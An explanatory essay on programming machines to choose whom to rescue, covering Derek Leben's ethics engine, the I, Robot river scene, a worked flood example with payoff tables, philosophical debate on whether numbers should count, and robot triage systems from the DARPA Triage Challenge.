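# Ethics engines for rescue decisions: programming a machine to choose whom to save

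## What an ethics engine is and what a rescue dilemma asks of it

An ethics engine is a program that makes a choice by applying an explicit moral rule to a description of people, actions and outcomes. The philosopher Derek Leben set out the idea under that name in *Ethics for Robots* (2018). He modelled it on chess programs and had in mind machines such as driverless cars, medical robots and search-and-rescue drones. The idea belongs to machine ethics, the study of how to make machines that take moral considerations into account when they act.

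One of Leben's illustrations comes from the 2004 film *I, Robot*. A crash sends two cars into a river, one carrying Del Spooner, a Chicago detective, and the other a young girl named Sarah. A passing robot can reach only one of them. According to IMDb's plot summary, the robot estimates Spooner's chance of survival at 45% and Sarah's at 11%, and it pulls him out although he wants it to save her. He blames the robot for her death.

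The robot's rule looks simple. It goes to whoever is more likely to live. Since it can rescue only one person, this maximises the expected number of survivors, which is 0.45 for one choice and 0.11 for the other. Spooner remarks that only a robot would decide like that. Leben thinks Spooner is probably right, because people who must pick one person to save tend to prefer a child to an adult and a woman to a man.

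The robot's designers could have given it other rules. Leben takes a list from the bioethicists Govind Persad, Alan Wertheimer and Ezekiel Emanuel that includes drawing lots, serving whoever came first, starting with the sickest or the youngest, and saving the most lives. Most of these have a precedent. Firefighters try to save as many people as they can, and Leben says that American military doctors in the Second World War gave penicillin to the soldiers most likely to recover, a rule very close to the film robot's. Leben writes that a rule of saving the worst-off or the most life-years (the years a person can expect to live if saved) would favour the girl, all else being equal.

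In the film, Spooner's chance of survival is about four times Sarah's. A life-years rule that multiplies each person's remaining years by their chance of survival would therefore favour Sarah only if she had about four times as many years left as Spooner. If she has seventy years left and he has forty, the ratio is less than two, so the rule favours Spooner. The robot could have been following this rule all along, and nobody could tell from this one rescue.

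Robotics Through Science Fiction's *I, Robot (2004)* (2018), a roboticist's review of the film, reports a blunter objection from a student in the reviewer's lab, who was watching a preview and wanted to know how on earth the robot could know the odds. The complaint is fair, but it concerns the prediction rather than the rule for choosing whom to save. Even if the figures of 45% and 11% were perfectly reliable, the robot would still need such a rule, and a robot applying a good rule to invented figures may well save the wrong person.

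### Why a rescue is not a trolley problem

The river scene is a rescue dilemma, a choice in which a rescuer can save some people but not all, and in which doing nothing saves no one. The same review misleadingly calls it a trolley problem.

The trolley problem comes from Philippa Foot's *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect* (1967). The driver of a runaway tram can only steer from one track to another, with five men working on one and one man on the other. Whichever track he takes, he kills somebody. Foot called this a conflict of negative duties, meaning duties not to injure. She compared it with a case in which a doctor is about to give one patient a massive dose of a scarce drug when five more patients arrive, each of whom needs only a fifth of that dose. A doctor who keeps the drug for the five injures nobody, and Foot described the choice as "weighing aid against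 aid". Killing a man to use his body to save the five would be different, because the doctor would be weighing an injury against aid.

In *The Trolley Problem*, Judith Jarvis Thomson (1985) described a bystander who can either throw a switch and kill one person, or leave it alone and let five die without killing anyone. Thomson thought it permissible for him to throw the switch. She noted in passing that the question of whether to save five rather than one concerns "a different kind of case".

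The robot at the river is in the same position as Foot's doctor. The crash has put both people in danger, and both will drown if the robot stays on the bank. If it dives for one of them, it does not harm the other.

"Do no harm" therefore gives the robot no answer. The first of Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, which the film borrows, forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, let one come to harm. Diving for Spooner, diving for Sarah and staying put all comply with the first half of the law and breach the second. The law contains no instruction to count deaths, so it gives no grounds for treating staying put as worse, even though two people would die instead of one. Leben argues more generally that "do no harm" is a decent rough guide but fails when every available action, including doing nothing, leads to harm for someone.

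Leben's engine scores outcomes, so it handles a trolley case and a rescue in the same way. In both, one action lowers one person's chance of survival by 99 points, and the other lowers several people's chances by 99 points each. This is contentious for the trolley case, because many people think that killing differs from failing to save, and the scores don't record that difference. In an ordinary rescue no option involves killing, so the omission matters much less, which makes rescue a fairer first test of such an engine.

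In *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, a survey of the field, Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020) argue that deciding not to act is also a moral decision, and that it gives up whatever good the machine could have done. They are replying to authors who would not let machines act on their own wherever people disagree about the right act. Their reply is especially strong in a rescue dilemma, because a machine that abstains leaves everyone to die. It is weaker if a human rescuer is at hand and has time to choose.

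### From the chess engine to the ethics engine

A chess program begins with a representation of which pieces stand on which squares. It then maps the possible moves and the positions they lead to. White has 20 possible first moves and Black has a set of replies to each, so the map grows into a tree too large for any program to complete. Claude Shannon, who described a chess program in 1950, estimated that there are around 10^120 possible games. Programs therefore look only a limited number of moves ahead.

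The next step is to give each position a value. Shannon counted a pawn as 1, a knight or bishop as 3, a rook as 5 and a queen as 9, and subtracted one side's total from the other's. A player who has captured the enemy queen but lost two rooks is slightly behind, at 9 − 10 = −1. The last step is a rule for choosing a move, and the simplest rule is to choose the move with the highest value.

Leben's ethics engine has four matching parts and one optional addition. It measures what he calls primary goods (life, health, opportunity and essential resources), which he assumes everyone wants, whatever else they want.

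| Part | Chess engine | Leben's ethics engine |
|---|---|---|
| Representation | Pieces and their squares | The people affected and the primary goods each one has |
| Map | Possible moves and the positions they produce | Available actions and each person's predicted state after each action |
| Valuation | One number for each position | For each person, the predicted state minus the prior state |
| Consent (optional) | None | A check of the numbers against people's own preferences |
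| Choice | For example, the highest number | Leximin: the action whose worst individual result is best, with a procedure for ties |

The prior state is how well off a person was before the emergency, and the engine measures gains and losses from there.

An ethics engine resembles a chess program less closely than the table makes it seem. A chess program can reduce a position to one number because it plays for one side, but an ethics engine has to keep a separate number for each person until the last step. These numbers form a payoff table, with one row per action and one column per person, and the decision rule then selects one row.

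Chess also gives programmers a way to test their choices, because a program with bad values for the pieces will lose games. Tolmeijer and colleagues point out that moral machines lack an agreed test like this. Anyone can check whether a thermostat turns the heating on at the right temperature, but people dispute what would count as a machine acting well. Leben disagrees, at least partly. He holds that morality's function is to solve problems of cooperation among self-interested agents, and that some rules do this better than others, much as some bridges stand up better than others. Most of his case for leximin depends on that claim, but the four-part structure does not, so someone who rejects the claim can keep the structure and use a different rule in its last part.

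### A worked example with two people

Leben illustrates the parts with an example of two people, Ethan and Sean, and three possible actions, labelled A, B and C here. Ethan starts with 12 units of primary goods and Sean with 34.

| Action | Ethan ends with | Sean ends with | Change for Ethan | Change for Sean | Worse of the two changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 4 | −9 | −30 | −30 |
| B | 33 | 48 | +21 | +14 | +14 |
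| C | 28 | 59 | +16 | +25 | +16 |

The rule finds the worst change in each row and selects the row where that figure is highest, which is C. (The book prints Ethan's change under C as 14, though 28 − 12 is 16. With the misprint, B and C tie at 14, the rule moves on to the next-worst figures, 25 against 21, and C still wins.)

A rule that added up the changes would also select C, with a total of 41 against 35 for B. But if the engine measured where people end up instead of how far they have moved, the same concern for the worst individual result would select B, because the person with less has 33 units under B and 28 under C. Leben's way of measuring therefore leaves Ethan, who began with about a third of what Sean had, 5 units poorer. A programmer can change who benefits by changing the baseline, without changing the moral rule.

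Leben puts the optional consent step between the valuation and the choice. The machine might ask Ethan whether he prefers B to C and C to A, as his numbers imply, and correct the numbers if he says no. Without such a step, the default values produce absurd results. Leben imagines a robot shop clerk that refuses to sell cigarettes because the sale would lower the customer's chance of survival by 0.00004 percent.

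The step is optional because emergencies often leave no time for it. Where there is time, Leben wants the machine to check that the person is not being coerced, is not a child, is not drunk or otherwise impaired, and understands what is at stake. The checks should get stricter as the possible loss grows.

According to TV Tropes, a wiki about storytelling, Spooner begged the robot to save the girl. It is hard to say whether Leben's engine should have followed his request, because Leben's book supports both answers. He writes that in an emergency a doctor must put saving the patient's life first. An injured man in a sinking car would also struggle to pass a strict test of competence. But Leben also writes that medical robots should always respect an explicit request from a patient who is able to make one. If that principle applies to the river rescue, Spooner's preference replaces the default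 value on his own survival. The girl's death may then be the only loss left to prevent, and an 11% chance of preventing it would be enough to send the robot to her.

### Writing the rule in, learning it, or both

Leben argues for his rule and then writes it into the engine. Tolmeijer and colleagues classify the ways to give a machine a moral rule, using a scheme that Allen, Smit and Wallach proposed in 2005. In a top-down approach, people write the rule in and the program reasons from it. This makes the program's behaviour predictable, but a programmer can lose or distort something when turning a loosely worded principle into code. In a bottom-up approach, the program learns from labelled examples of good and bad choices, but it may learn the wrong rule or fail on cases unlike its examples. Hybrid approaches combine the two. For example, a programmer might fix which factors count and let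 the program learn from people's judgments how much each one counts.

Leben distrusts learning from human behaviour alone, because people favour those who are related or familiar to them, and because whole societies have approved of slavery. Someone has to decide first which data are morally relevant. In the river case, a program that learned from human rescue choices would probably pick up the preference for children along with the preference for women, and the choices alone would not show whether either was a bias or a sound principle. Leben means his framework to guide learning systems as well as written rules.

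On the definition above, an ethics engine needs an explicit rule when it chooses, wherever the rule came from. *Computational Machine Ethics*, a more recent survey by Zhong, Song and colleagues (2025), uses the philosopher James Moor's term "explicit ethical agent" for a machine that represents moral principles and reasons from them. It too offers a chess program as the non-moral parallel. A cash machine, by contrast, pays out the right amount because its programmers made it do so, and it contains no representation of honesty.

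Early explicit ethics programs date from the mid-2000s. One of them, Jeremy, picked the action that would bring the most pleasure to the people it affected, while a companion program, W.D., weighed several duties against each other. By 2020, Tolmeijer and colleagues had described 48 machines, most of them top-down and a little under a quarter hybrid. More than half of the publications offered no evaluation or only an informal one. Five years later, Zhong and colleagues reported a surge of datasets for machines to learn from, including the 40 million decisions about driverless-car accidents that the Moral Machine website collected from the public. They add that a program that depends on such data is less transparent than one with a written rule.

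## Describing the people, the options and what each person stands to lose

Someone has to describe the case to an ethics engine before it can apply any moral rule. Suppose a flood has cut off three houses with four people in them, and a rescue boat has time to reach only one house.

| House | Who is there | Chance of being alive in a month, before the flood | The same, if the boat comes | The same, if the boat goes elsewhere | Years left for a survivor |
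|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A girl of 8 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 75 |
| B | Two people of 70 (figures for each) | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 15 |
| C | A critically ill man of 40 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 10 |

Anyone who fills in a table like this has already made several moral decisions. This table includes ages and an illness but no jobs or religions, covers the next month rather than the next day or ten years, and leaves out what the four people want.

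### Which facts the engine may use

Leben includes a fact about a person if it affects that person's share of primary goods. He admits age, sex, size, biological functioning and location. He excludes race, religion, nationality, sexual orientation, personality, intelligence, occupation, economic class and political attitudes, which he regards as social facts that depend on a person's relations to others and seldom affect primary goods. He would withhold the excluded facts from the machine rather than regulate its decisions.

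Leben gives two arguments against using social categories. People within a group vary so much that membership predicts little about any one of them, and it is disrespectful to treat someone as an interchangeable member of a group even when the prediction is correct. Both arguments seem to count against using age as well. People of 70 vary widely in fitness, and an engine that gives two of them the same 0.30 because they are both 70 is treating them as interchangeable. Leben answers that age and size are intrinsic physical features of the individual. That distinguishes them from religion, but the engine still uses them by looking up what happened to other people.

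Age can also serve two purposes. Leben would let a driverless car detect a pedestrian's age because older people may be less likely to survive a crash. But age also indicates how many years a person has left, so a programmer who includes it to estimate survival also makes it possible for the engine to weigh remaining years. In the flood, the two 70-year-olds have a better chance of surviving than the girl if the boat comes for them, but a fifth as many years left. A designer who wants age to count only towards survival could give the engine the finished survival estimates and withhold both the ages and the remaining years. Some laws restrict the use of age or disability in such decisions.

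Physical facts can reflect social ones. Years of bad housing and poor medical care may damage someone's lungs, and an engine with no data on economic class will still score that person lower because of the damage. Skin tone can also affect the measurements. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (Longo, 2026), a review of the ethics of rescue drones, describes tests in which a drone's heart-rate estimates were off by 14.3 beats per minute overall and failed in a third of recordings. Skin tone, movement, blood and dirt all affected the readings. So an engine that is never given anyone's race may still use less accurate measurements for people of some races than others. Designers can keep race and skin tone out of the decision and still record them during testing. Without those records, they would struggle to find the problem.

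An excluded fact can also pass Leben's own test. If one of the people in House B is a doctor who could treat the others once ashore, her occupation affects their chances of survival, but his list of social facts would still exclude it. Someone will occasionally die as a result, but an engine that considered occupations would have to judge how useful everybody is, and its designers would probably get that wrong more often.

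Animals are an easier case for him. He ranks them below humans and counts their welfare only when no human stands to lose any primary goods, so a dog in House A would not get a column in the payoff table.

### Turning outcomes into numbers

Leben measures life and health by the probability of survival. The machine finds past cases in which people of similar age and size went through something similar, and uses the share who survived as its estimate, which might be 1% for one kind of accident and 95% for another. Its confidence in the estimate depends on how closely the past cases resemble the new one. He thinks that with a large enough database, a machine could determine whether being shot or being poisoned is worse for a person's health.

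The machine's estimate of a person's chance of survival depends on whom it counts as similar. The man in House C belongs with men of 40, with critically ill patients and with people caught in floods. These groups have different survival rates, and few people on record belong to all of them. If the machine uses a narrow group, it has too few cases for a reliable estimate, but a broad group leaves out what is unusual about him. Statisticians call this the reference class problem, and a bigger database only partly solves it.

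A rescue also calls for two estimates of each person's chance of survival, one if rescued and one if left. The robot in *I, Robot* compared a single figure for each person, which is enough only if whoever it leaves is certain to drown. Leben gives the example of a lifeguard choosing between a good swimmer and someone who cannot swim. The non-swimmer will almost certainly die without help, but the swimmer might tread water for a while and have a 50% chance of surviving. The estimate for being left is likely to be less reliable, because rescuers tend to leave people who look safe or beyond help, and records of those people are a poor guide to anyone in between.

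The time span used to measure survival also affects how much each person stands to lose, even if their condition stays the same. The man in House C had a 0.50 chance of surviving the month even without the flood, and losing the boat lowers that chance by 0.48. Measured over a single day, his chance before the flood would have been close to 1, and he would stand to lose nearly as much as the girl.

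Survival probability doesn't measure how long people live afterwards, so the flood table has a separate column for years. It doesn't measure disability either. Leben proposes estimating the opportunity lost to a disability, such as blindness, by comparing blind people's share of the population with their share of the people doing a broad sample of ordinary activities, such as owning a home or having a career. In his example, the shares are 0.01% and 0.001%. He calls this a 10% restriction of opportunity, but a share one-tenth of the expected size looks more like a 90% restriction.

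He does not specify how to weigh losing mobility against losing life, because reasonable people weigh them differently. Instead, the engine compares a person's worst loss in any category under each action, which lets a robot injure someone slightly to free them from a kidnapper. In the flood example, every outcome is a chance of survival, so there are no different kinds of loss to compare.

### Letting people revise their own numbers

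All these figures are defaults. Leben's consent step lets people correct their own, in speech, in writing or by implication, if there is time and they pass his checks. The last check is whether the person understands what is at stake, and it covers only the decision being made. A cancer patient has to understand cancer and its treatments, but doesn't need to know about trains. Someone refusing a place in a boat would presumably have to know that the water is still rising.

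The case of Mary Northern shows how hard the last check is to apply. Northern, a 72-year-old woman in Tennessee with gangrene in both feet, refused to let surgeons amputate them. Her doctors decided that she was not competent to refuse, although a judge remarked that she seemed competent apart from her denial about her disease. Leben thinks a medical robot should have done as she asked. Because even doctors and judges find incompetence hard to identify, he would have robots treat a patient as incompetent only if she is unconscious or otherwise unable to respond.

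This standard is hard to reconcile with his own procedure. A test of knowledge is meant to identify people who are lucid but do not grasp the danger, but under the simpler standard the robot must obey them. If a man in a flooded house refuses rescue, shouting that the river never reaches the upper floor, the boat would discount his refusal under the procedure but leave him there under the simpler standard.

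Emergencies seldom leave time for either, so the engine keeps its defaults. Even if the boat's crew could telephone all three houses, the calls would probably change very little. Consent lets each person revise their own column of the payoff table, but nearly everyone in a flood wants to live, which is already the default assumption. Consent can settle a conflict between one person's goods, such as health and cigarettes, but the crew faces a conflict between the goods of different people.

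If both people in House B give up their places and ask for the boat to go to the girl, the engine could set their losses from being left to zero. If only one of them asks, the other's loss still counts in full.

Relying on preferences that people recorded earlier, instead of asking them, is dangerous because those preferences may concern a different decision. After Hurricane Katrina in 2005, Memorial Medical Center in New Orleans lost power and was surrounded by floodwater. Leben, drawing on a book by the journalist Sheri Fink, recounts that the hospital's medical chairman put patients with do-not-resuscitate orders last in line for evacuation and later explained that they had "least to lose". But a patient who declines resuscitation has only said what doctors should do if her heart stops, and has not agreed to be evacuated last.

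### How triage robots gather the inputs

Robots have begun to collect some of this information in the DARPA Triage Challenge, a contest in which the US military's research agency stages disasters with actors and manikins as casualties. (Triage means deciding whom to treat first.) The final simulated a tornado at an open-air market with 54 casualties, some trapped in basements or slumped in cars. Violante (2026) reports in *DARPA Triage Challenge, vince RoboScout con droni e robot Spot* that the University of Maryland's RoboScout team won the $1.5 million grand prize with custom-built drones and three four-legged Spot robots from Boston Dynamics.

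*A Bayesian Reasoning Framework for Robotic Systems in Autonomous Casualty Triage* (Rusiecki, Morales and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier entry from a Carnegie Mellon team that came fourth of eleven in the first round. Its two drones found people from the air with ordinary and thermal cameras. Three Spot robots then walked up to each casualty and examined them without touching them, using cameras, radar, a laser scanner and a microphone. Separate programs checked for nine signs: severe bleeding, trouble breathing, injuries to the head, torso, arms and legs, and the responses of the eyes, voice and body.

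Programs that work separately can leave gaps or contradict each other. One might detect an amputated limb while another sees a small movement and reports that the casualty is moving normally. The team combined their outputs with a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each sign is a node and arrows run from a sign to those that depend on it. Each node has a table of probabilities for every state of the nodes that point to it, which the formula below calls its parents, Pa(Xᵢ). The probability of any complete set of signs is the product of the entries:

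P(X₁, …, Xₙ) = P(X₁ | Pa(X₁)) × … × P(Xₙ | Pa(Xₙ))

Once the robot has observed some of the signs, the network calculates the probabilities of the others. The team found no public data on mass-casualty incidents for estimating the network's probability tables, so it interviewed three experts in emergency medicine and converted their descriptions into probabilities. It assigned strong links, such as the one from a leg amputation to severe bleeding, a probability between 0.8 and 0.95, and moderate links a probability between 0.4 and 0.6.

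The team set the probability that a casualty with a head wound has closed eyes at 0.7. Suppose, for illustration, that 30% of casualties have a head wound and 20% of the rest have closed eyes. A robot that sees closed eyes but cannot see the back of the head can then calculate the probability of a wound as (0.7 × 0.3) / (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.21 / 0.35 = 0.6, twice the 0.3 it would estimate without seeing the eyes.

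The team tested the network on 20 casualties, which makes 180 findings in all.

| | Detectors alone | Detectors and network |
|---|---|---|
| Findings reported | 55 (31%) | 171 (95%) |
| Findings correct | 25 (14%) | 96 (53%) |

*Multimodal Bayesian Network for Robust Assessment of Casualties in Autonomous Triage* (2025) reports these results from two scenarios, an open battlefield and a convoy ambush, each limited to thirty minutes. A hardware failure ruined the team's data from a simulated plane crash.

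The network helps mostly by filling gaps in what the detectors report. Fewer than half of the detectors' own findings were correct, and the network raised that share only to 56%. The detectors never reported anything about head injuries, yet 15 of the network's 19 answers about them were correct, all inferred from other signs and the experts' tables. But 7 of its 19 answers about severe bleeding were wrong, and a casualty can bleed to death within minutes. DARPA's scoring treats bleeding and breathing as the most urgent signs and gives them 8 of the 12 points available per casualty. A correct report earns only half the points if it arrives too late for treatment to be likely to prevent death.

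The robots never found the twentieth casualty. An ethics engine gives someone in that position no score, because its payoff table has no column for them. Longo worries that once remote triage becomes routine, only people visible to the system will be treated as eligible for rescue, and people under debris or indoors will be overlooked.

*A Multi-Robot Platform for Robotic Triage Combining Onboard Sensing and Foundation Models* (Hughes, Hussing and colleagues, 2025) describes the University of Pennsylvania's entry, which used a drone and wheeled robots. In the first year, the team used a neural network to estimate heart rates from video. Its estimates often looked reasonable beside readings from a chest belt, but further analysis suggested that it tended to give a figure between 72 and 78 beats per minute whatever the true rate was. In the second year, the team switched to radar, which movement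 can easily disrupt, so the robots asked casualties through a loudspeaker to keep still. Injuries were also hard to assess. On the team's own test images, its best program for head injuries was right 83.5% of the time, but its best program for severe bleeding, a yes-or-no question, was right only 50.5% of the time.

The heart-rate failure is worse for an ethics engine than its average error suggests. A program that gives a typical answer when it does not know makes the people in the worst condition look healthier than they are, and several of the rival rules would put those people first. The Bayesian network has a milder version of this risk, since with little evidence it relies on the experts' idea of a typical casualty. Rusiecki and colleagues also warn that a small error in one detector could spread through the network, though they saw no case of it. Longo objects to showing operators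 a single confidence score, which hides such differences. He wants testers to count missed people, unusable readings and reversed priorities as well as measure average accuracy.

Even perfect readings would not supply the figures in the flood table. The robots measure a casualty's present condition, but an ethics engine needs the chances of survival with and without help. A woman who is bleeding badly may have an excellent chance with a tourniquet and almost none without one, while a man with equally alarming signs may die either way.

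For now, the designers leave that judgment to people. The Pennsylvania robots send responders a map on which the colour of each casualty's icon shows the severity of their condition, with a photograph and a full report behind it. PSC, the supercomputing centre whose machine the Carnegie Mellon team used to build its AI, says the robots help guide human medics to the patients who need them first. *ATRACT* (2026) also includes human oversight in its design for a drone system that assesses battlefield casualties, and Rusiecki and colleagues want such systems "to aid, not replace, human experts". Longo specifies that drones may search and map by themselves, but people should decide rescue priorities and how much risk responders accept. This division may be hard to maintain in practice, because a medic with 54 casualties and a few minutes will probably rely on the icon colours to decide whom to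 treat first.

### The payoff table for the flood

An engine that chose for itself would need a payoff table. The flood table has three rows, one for each house the boat could reach. Each cell gives a person's chance of being alive in a month and, in brackets, how much that differs from their chance before the flood. Leben's engine uses the figure in brackets.

| Action | Girl of 8 (A) | First person of 70 (B) | Second person of 70 (B) | Ill man of 40 (C) |
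|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go to House A | 0.60 (−0.40) | 0.30 (−0.65) | 0.30 (−0.65) | 0.02 (−0.48) |
| Go to House B | 0.10 (−0.90) | 0.90 (−0.05) | 0.90 (−0.05) | 0.02 (−0.48) |
| Go to House C | 0.10 (−0.90) | 0.30 (−0.65) | 0.30 (−0.65) | 0.50 (0.00) |

The table doesn't need a fourth row for keeping the boat ashore. Everyone in that row would have the figure for being left behind, so compared with each of the other rows, it would be worse for at least one person and better for no one.

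The table does not show whether the fates of the two people in House B are linked. If they are independent, the chance that at least one person survives without the boat is 1 − 0.7² = 0.51. If the house will either hold or collapse with both of them inside, the chance is only 0.30. A designer who thinks it especially bad for a whole household to die would therefore have to record that risk separately.

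## Saving the most lives or the most life-years

The simplest way to choose a row of the payoff table is to add up the benefits to everyone in it. A rule of saving the most lives adds up each person's gain in their chance of survival:

L(a) = Σᵢ (pᵢ(a) − qᵢ)

Here a is an action, such as going to House A. The term pᵢ(a) is person i's chance of being alive in a month if the boat does a, and qᵢ is that person's chance if no boat comes for them. A life-years rule multiplies each gain by yᵢ, the years the person has left if they survive:

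Y(a) = Σᵢ (pᵢ(a) − qᵢ) × yᵢ

Anyone the boat does not reach gains nothing, so each total depends on a single house.

| House | Gain in survival | Years left | Extra lives | Extra life-years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (girl of 8) | 0.50 | 75 | 0.50 | 37.5 |
| B (two people of 70) | 0.60 each | 15 each | 1.20 | 18 |
| C (ill man of 40) | 0.48 | 10 | 0.48 | 4.8 |

The boat goes to the two 70-year-olds under the most-lives rule and to the girl under the life-years rule. Saving a 70-year-old adds 9 life-years, so House B would need five people that age to exceed the girl's total.

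Better measurements would probably not end this disagreement. Rescuing the girl is the better choice by life-years if it raises her chance of survival by more than 0.24, and going to House B is the better choice by lives saved if it raises each 70-year-old's chance by more than 0.25. Neither result would change if either estimate were twice the true value.

Adding also removes two of the earlier difficulties. If the engine measures losses from before the flood, every row's total falls by 2.68 lives, so the choice of baseline doesn't change the ranking. It also doesn't matter whether the two people in House B would live or die together, because the expected number of survivors is the same either way.

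### Adjusting the years for health and time

Health economists often convert life-years into quality-adjusted life-years (QALYs) before adding them. They multiply each year by a weight, usually between 0 (as bad as being dead) and 1 (full health). Suppose a designer gives the ill man's years a weight of 0.5 and the 70-year-olds' years a weight of 0.8. House C then scores 2.4 and House B 14.4, while the girl, if she is healthy, still scores 37.5. But if the girl's years had a weight below 0.48 and the 70-year-olds' years counted in full, the boat would go to House B.

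Discounting makes a year count for less the further off it is. At an annual rate r, y future years are worth (1 − (1 + r)^−y) / r.

| Discount rate | House A | House B | House C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 37.5 | 18.0 | 4.8 |
| 3% | 14.9 | 14.3 | 4.1 |
| 3.5% | 13.2 | 13.8 | 4.0 |

At a discount rate of 3% the boat still goes to the girl, but at 3.5% it goes to the 70-year-olds. Most of her years are so distant that they hardly count, and at the higher rate her 75th counts less than a tenth as much as her first. One common reason for discounting money is that people can invest it and have more later. Nobody can invest a year of life, so that reason does not apply directly to life-years. A designer who copies a rate from a health-economics manual could change whom the boat saves without noticing that choosing the rate is a moral decision.

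### Whether the numbers should count

Both rules add up benefits to different people. John Taurek (1977), in *Should the Numbers Count?*, argued that adding benefits this way is a mistake. In a case he took from Foot, a scarce drug can save either one patient who needs all of it or five others. If all six were strangers to him, Taurek would flip a coin to give each a 50% chance of being saved. He would do the same if the choice were between fifty people and one.

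His argument starts from the patient who needs the whole supply, whom he calls David. Taurek thinks David would do nothing wrong by taking the drug if he owned it, and neither would a friend who owned it and gave it to him. But a duty to save the five would not vanish just because the drug's owner liked David. Taurek concludes that nobody has such a duty, unless a contract or an official role creates one.

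Derek Parfit (1978) replied in *Innumerate Ethics* that David's permission is agent-relative, meaning that he has it because the life at stake is his own. On this view, it does not extend to a bystander who would lose nothing either way. Parfit cited another case, in which Taurek held that a person may keep his own arm rather than save a stranger's life, and that a third party may therefore save the person's arm and let the stranger die. Parfit thought almost everyone would reject the claim about the third party. His reply fits an ethics engine especially well, since the program steering the boat has no friends in the houses and loses nothing wherever it goes.

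Taurek's other argument is harder to dismiss. If David is told that five deaths are worse than one, he can ask, "Worse for whom?" Each of the six people stands to lose one life, and nobody stands to lose five. Taurek compared this to a crowd of people with minor headaches, which do not add up to a migraine for anyone. If a fire threatened six equally valuable objects, he would save five rather than one because their value to him adds up. But people matter to him because each person cares about their own fate.

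Parfit answered that suffering can be added up even when nobody feels the total. Someone might decide that fifty minor headaches over a lifetime would be worse than a single migraine, although he would never have them all at once. If fifty people each had one of those headaches, the total suffering would be about the same. Parfit also denied that saving the larger group shows unequal concern: "Each counts for one. That is why more count for more." But a coin toss also counts each person once, by giving everyone the same chance, so his argument needs the further claim that an outcome is better when more people survive.

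Frances Kamm argued for that claim in *Morality, Mortality* (1993). Suppose a rescuer can save either David or two strangers, Ann and Ben. It would be worse if Ann and Ben both died than if only Ann did, since the extra death is bad for Ben and good for nobody. Ann's death alone would be as bad as David's alone. So it would be worse for Ann and Ben to die than for David to die. The argument doesn't add losses together, but it assumes a point of view from which one person's death can be exactly as bad as another's. Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2019* (2019), a set of course notes, describes how Kamm supports this with a case in which Joe's headache disappears whenever Jim's begins. It seems natural to say that the world gets neither better nor worse. Taurek would presumably reply that we can say only that it gets worse for Jim and better for Joe.

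T. M. Scanlon tried to reach the same result without appealing to an impersonal point of view. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), he allows only individuals to object to a moral principle, so the five cannot pool their complaints. If the choice is between David and Ann, their claims are tied and a coin toss is fair. If Ben then joins Ann and the rescuer still tosses a coin, Ben can object that the rescuer is acting as if he were not there. On Scanlon's view, Ben's claim breaks the tie, and the rescuer should save Ann and Ben. Leben accepts a similar argument and uses it to explain why numbers matter in his engine when the losses are equal.

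Michael Otsuka objected that Ben's claim breaks the tie only in combination with Ann's. On its own it would match David's, so Scanlon seems to be weighing groups after all. Real rescues also seldom produce exact ties. In the flood, each 70-year-old gains 0.60 from the boat and the girl gains 0.50. If survival chances measure the strength of a claim, each person in House B has a stronger claim than the girl, even before anyone counts the second person. But if years count as well, the girl's claim is worth 37.5 and each of theirs is worth 9, so the boat should go to her. Parfit's and Kamm's arguments have a similar gap. They support giving more weight to larger numbers of people when everyone faces the same loss, but under a life-years rule the girl stands to lose more than either 70-year-old.

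### A boat that belongs to everyone

Taurek himself might not toss a coin for the flood boat. He discussed a coastguard captain evacuating a volcanic island, with a large crowd at the north end and a handful of people at the south. He granted that the captain may have a duty to go north, but he based it on an agreement among the islanders rather than on adding up the lives at each end. The islanders own the ship together, and if none of them knows where they will be when the volcano erupts, each can accept a policy of saving the larger group because it gives each of them the best chance of being saved.

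This argument suits an ethics engine better than a passer-by with a drug, because somebody has to choose the engine's rule before the emergency. But as Taurek noticed, if most of the islanders live in the north, the few southerners know from the start that the policy will tend to work against them. The same is true of flood victims who live alone, since a most-lives rule will usually send the boat past them to a larger household.

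Parfit suggested that when a rescue service will favour five people over David, the five should pay his share of the cost. That might make the arrangement a fair bargain, but it would be little comfort to someone stranded on a roof in a flood. An agency also could hardly offer cheaper flood cover to everyone who lives alone.

### Drawing lots

A weighted lottery is a compromise between tossing a coin and always saving the larger group. In the simplest version, every person gets one ticket and the boat goes to the winner's house. A larger group therefore has better odds, but a person alone still has a chance. Tank, Wendler and Carstensen-Mainka (2024), in *Absolute Fairness and Weighted Lotteries*, describe such lotteries as a balance between comparative and absolute fairness. Roughly, comparative fairness concerns how a person fares next to others with equal claims, and absolute fairness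 concerns whether people's claims are met at all. The lottery could also address Ben's complaint, because his ticket improves his side's odds.

Cohen (2014), in *Don't Count on Taurek*, points out that Taurek rejects any duty to hold a weighted lottery, as well as any duty to save the greater number. Lawlor, in *Taurek, Numbers and Probabilities*, thinks that numbers matter but that giving people equal chances matters too, so a coin toss can be right when the groups are nearly equal in size, such as 1,000,000 people against 1,000,001. In the flood, choosing House B would save more than twice as many extra lives as choosing either other house, so Lawlor's exception would probably not apply.

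Taurek assumed that everyone the rescuer leaves behind will die. Under that assumption, an equal chance of rescue gives everyone an equal chance of survival, but in the flood it does not. If the engine picks one of the three houses at random, the girl's chance of surviving is 27%, each 70-year-old's is 50% and the ill man's is 18%. Giving all four the same chance, about 30%, would mean almost never sending the boat to House B.

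| Method | Chance of going to A | Chance of going to B | Chance of going to C | Expected extra lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Save the most lives | 0% | 100% | 0% | 1.20 |
| One ticket per person | 25% | 50% | 25% | 0.85 |
| One ticket per house | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0.73 |
| Equal chances of survival | 41% | 0.5% | 59% | 0.49 |

A designer who wants "equal chances" therefore has to specify chances of what. Philosophers have paid less attention to cases with unequal odds than to cases with unequal numbers. One of the few papers on unequal odds, by Eduardo Rivera-López (2008, cited in *Against Leben's Rawlsian Collision Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, 2017), holds that they raise a problem with the same structure as unequal numbers.

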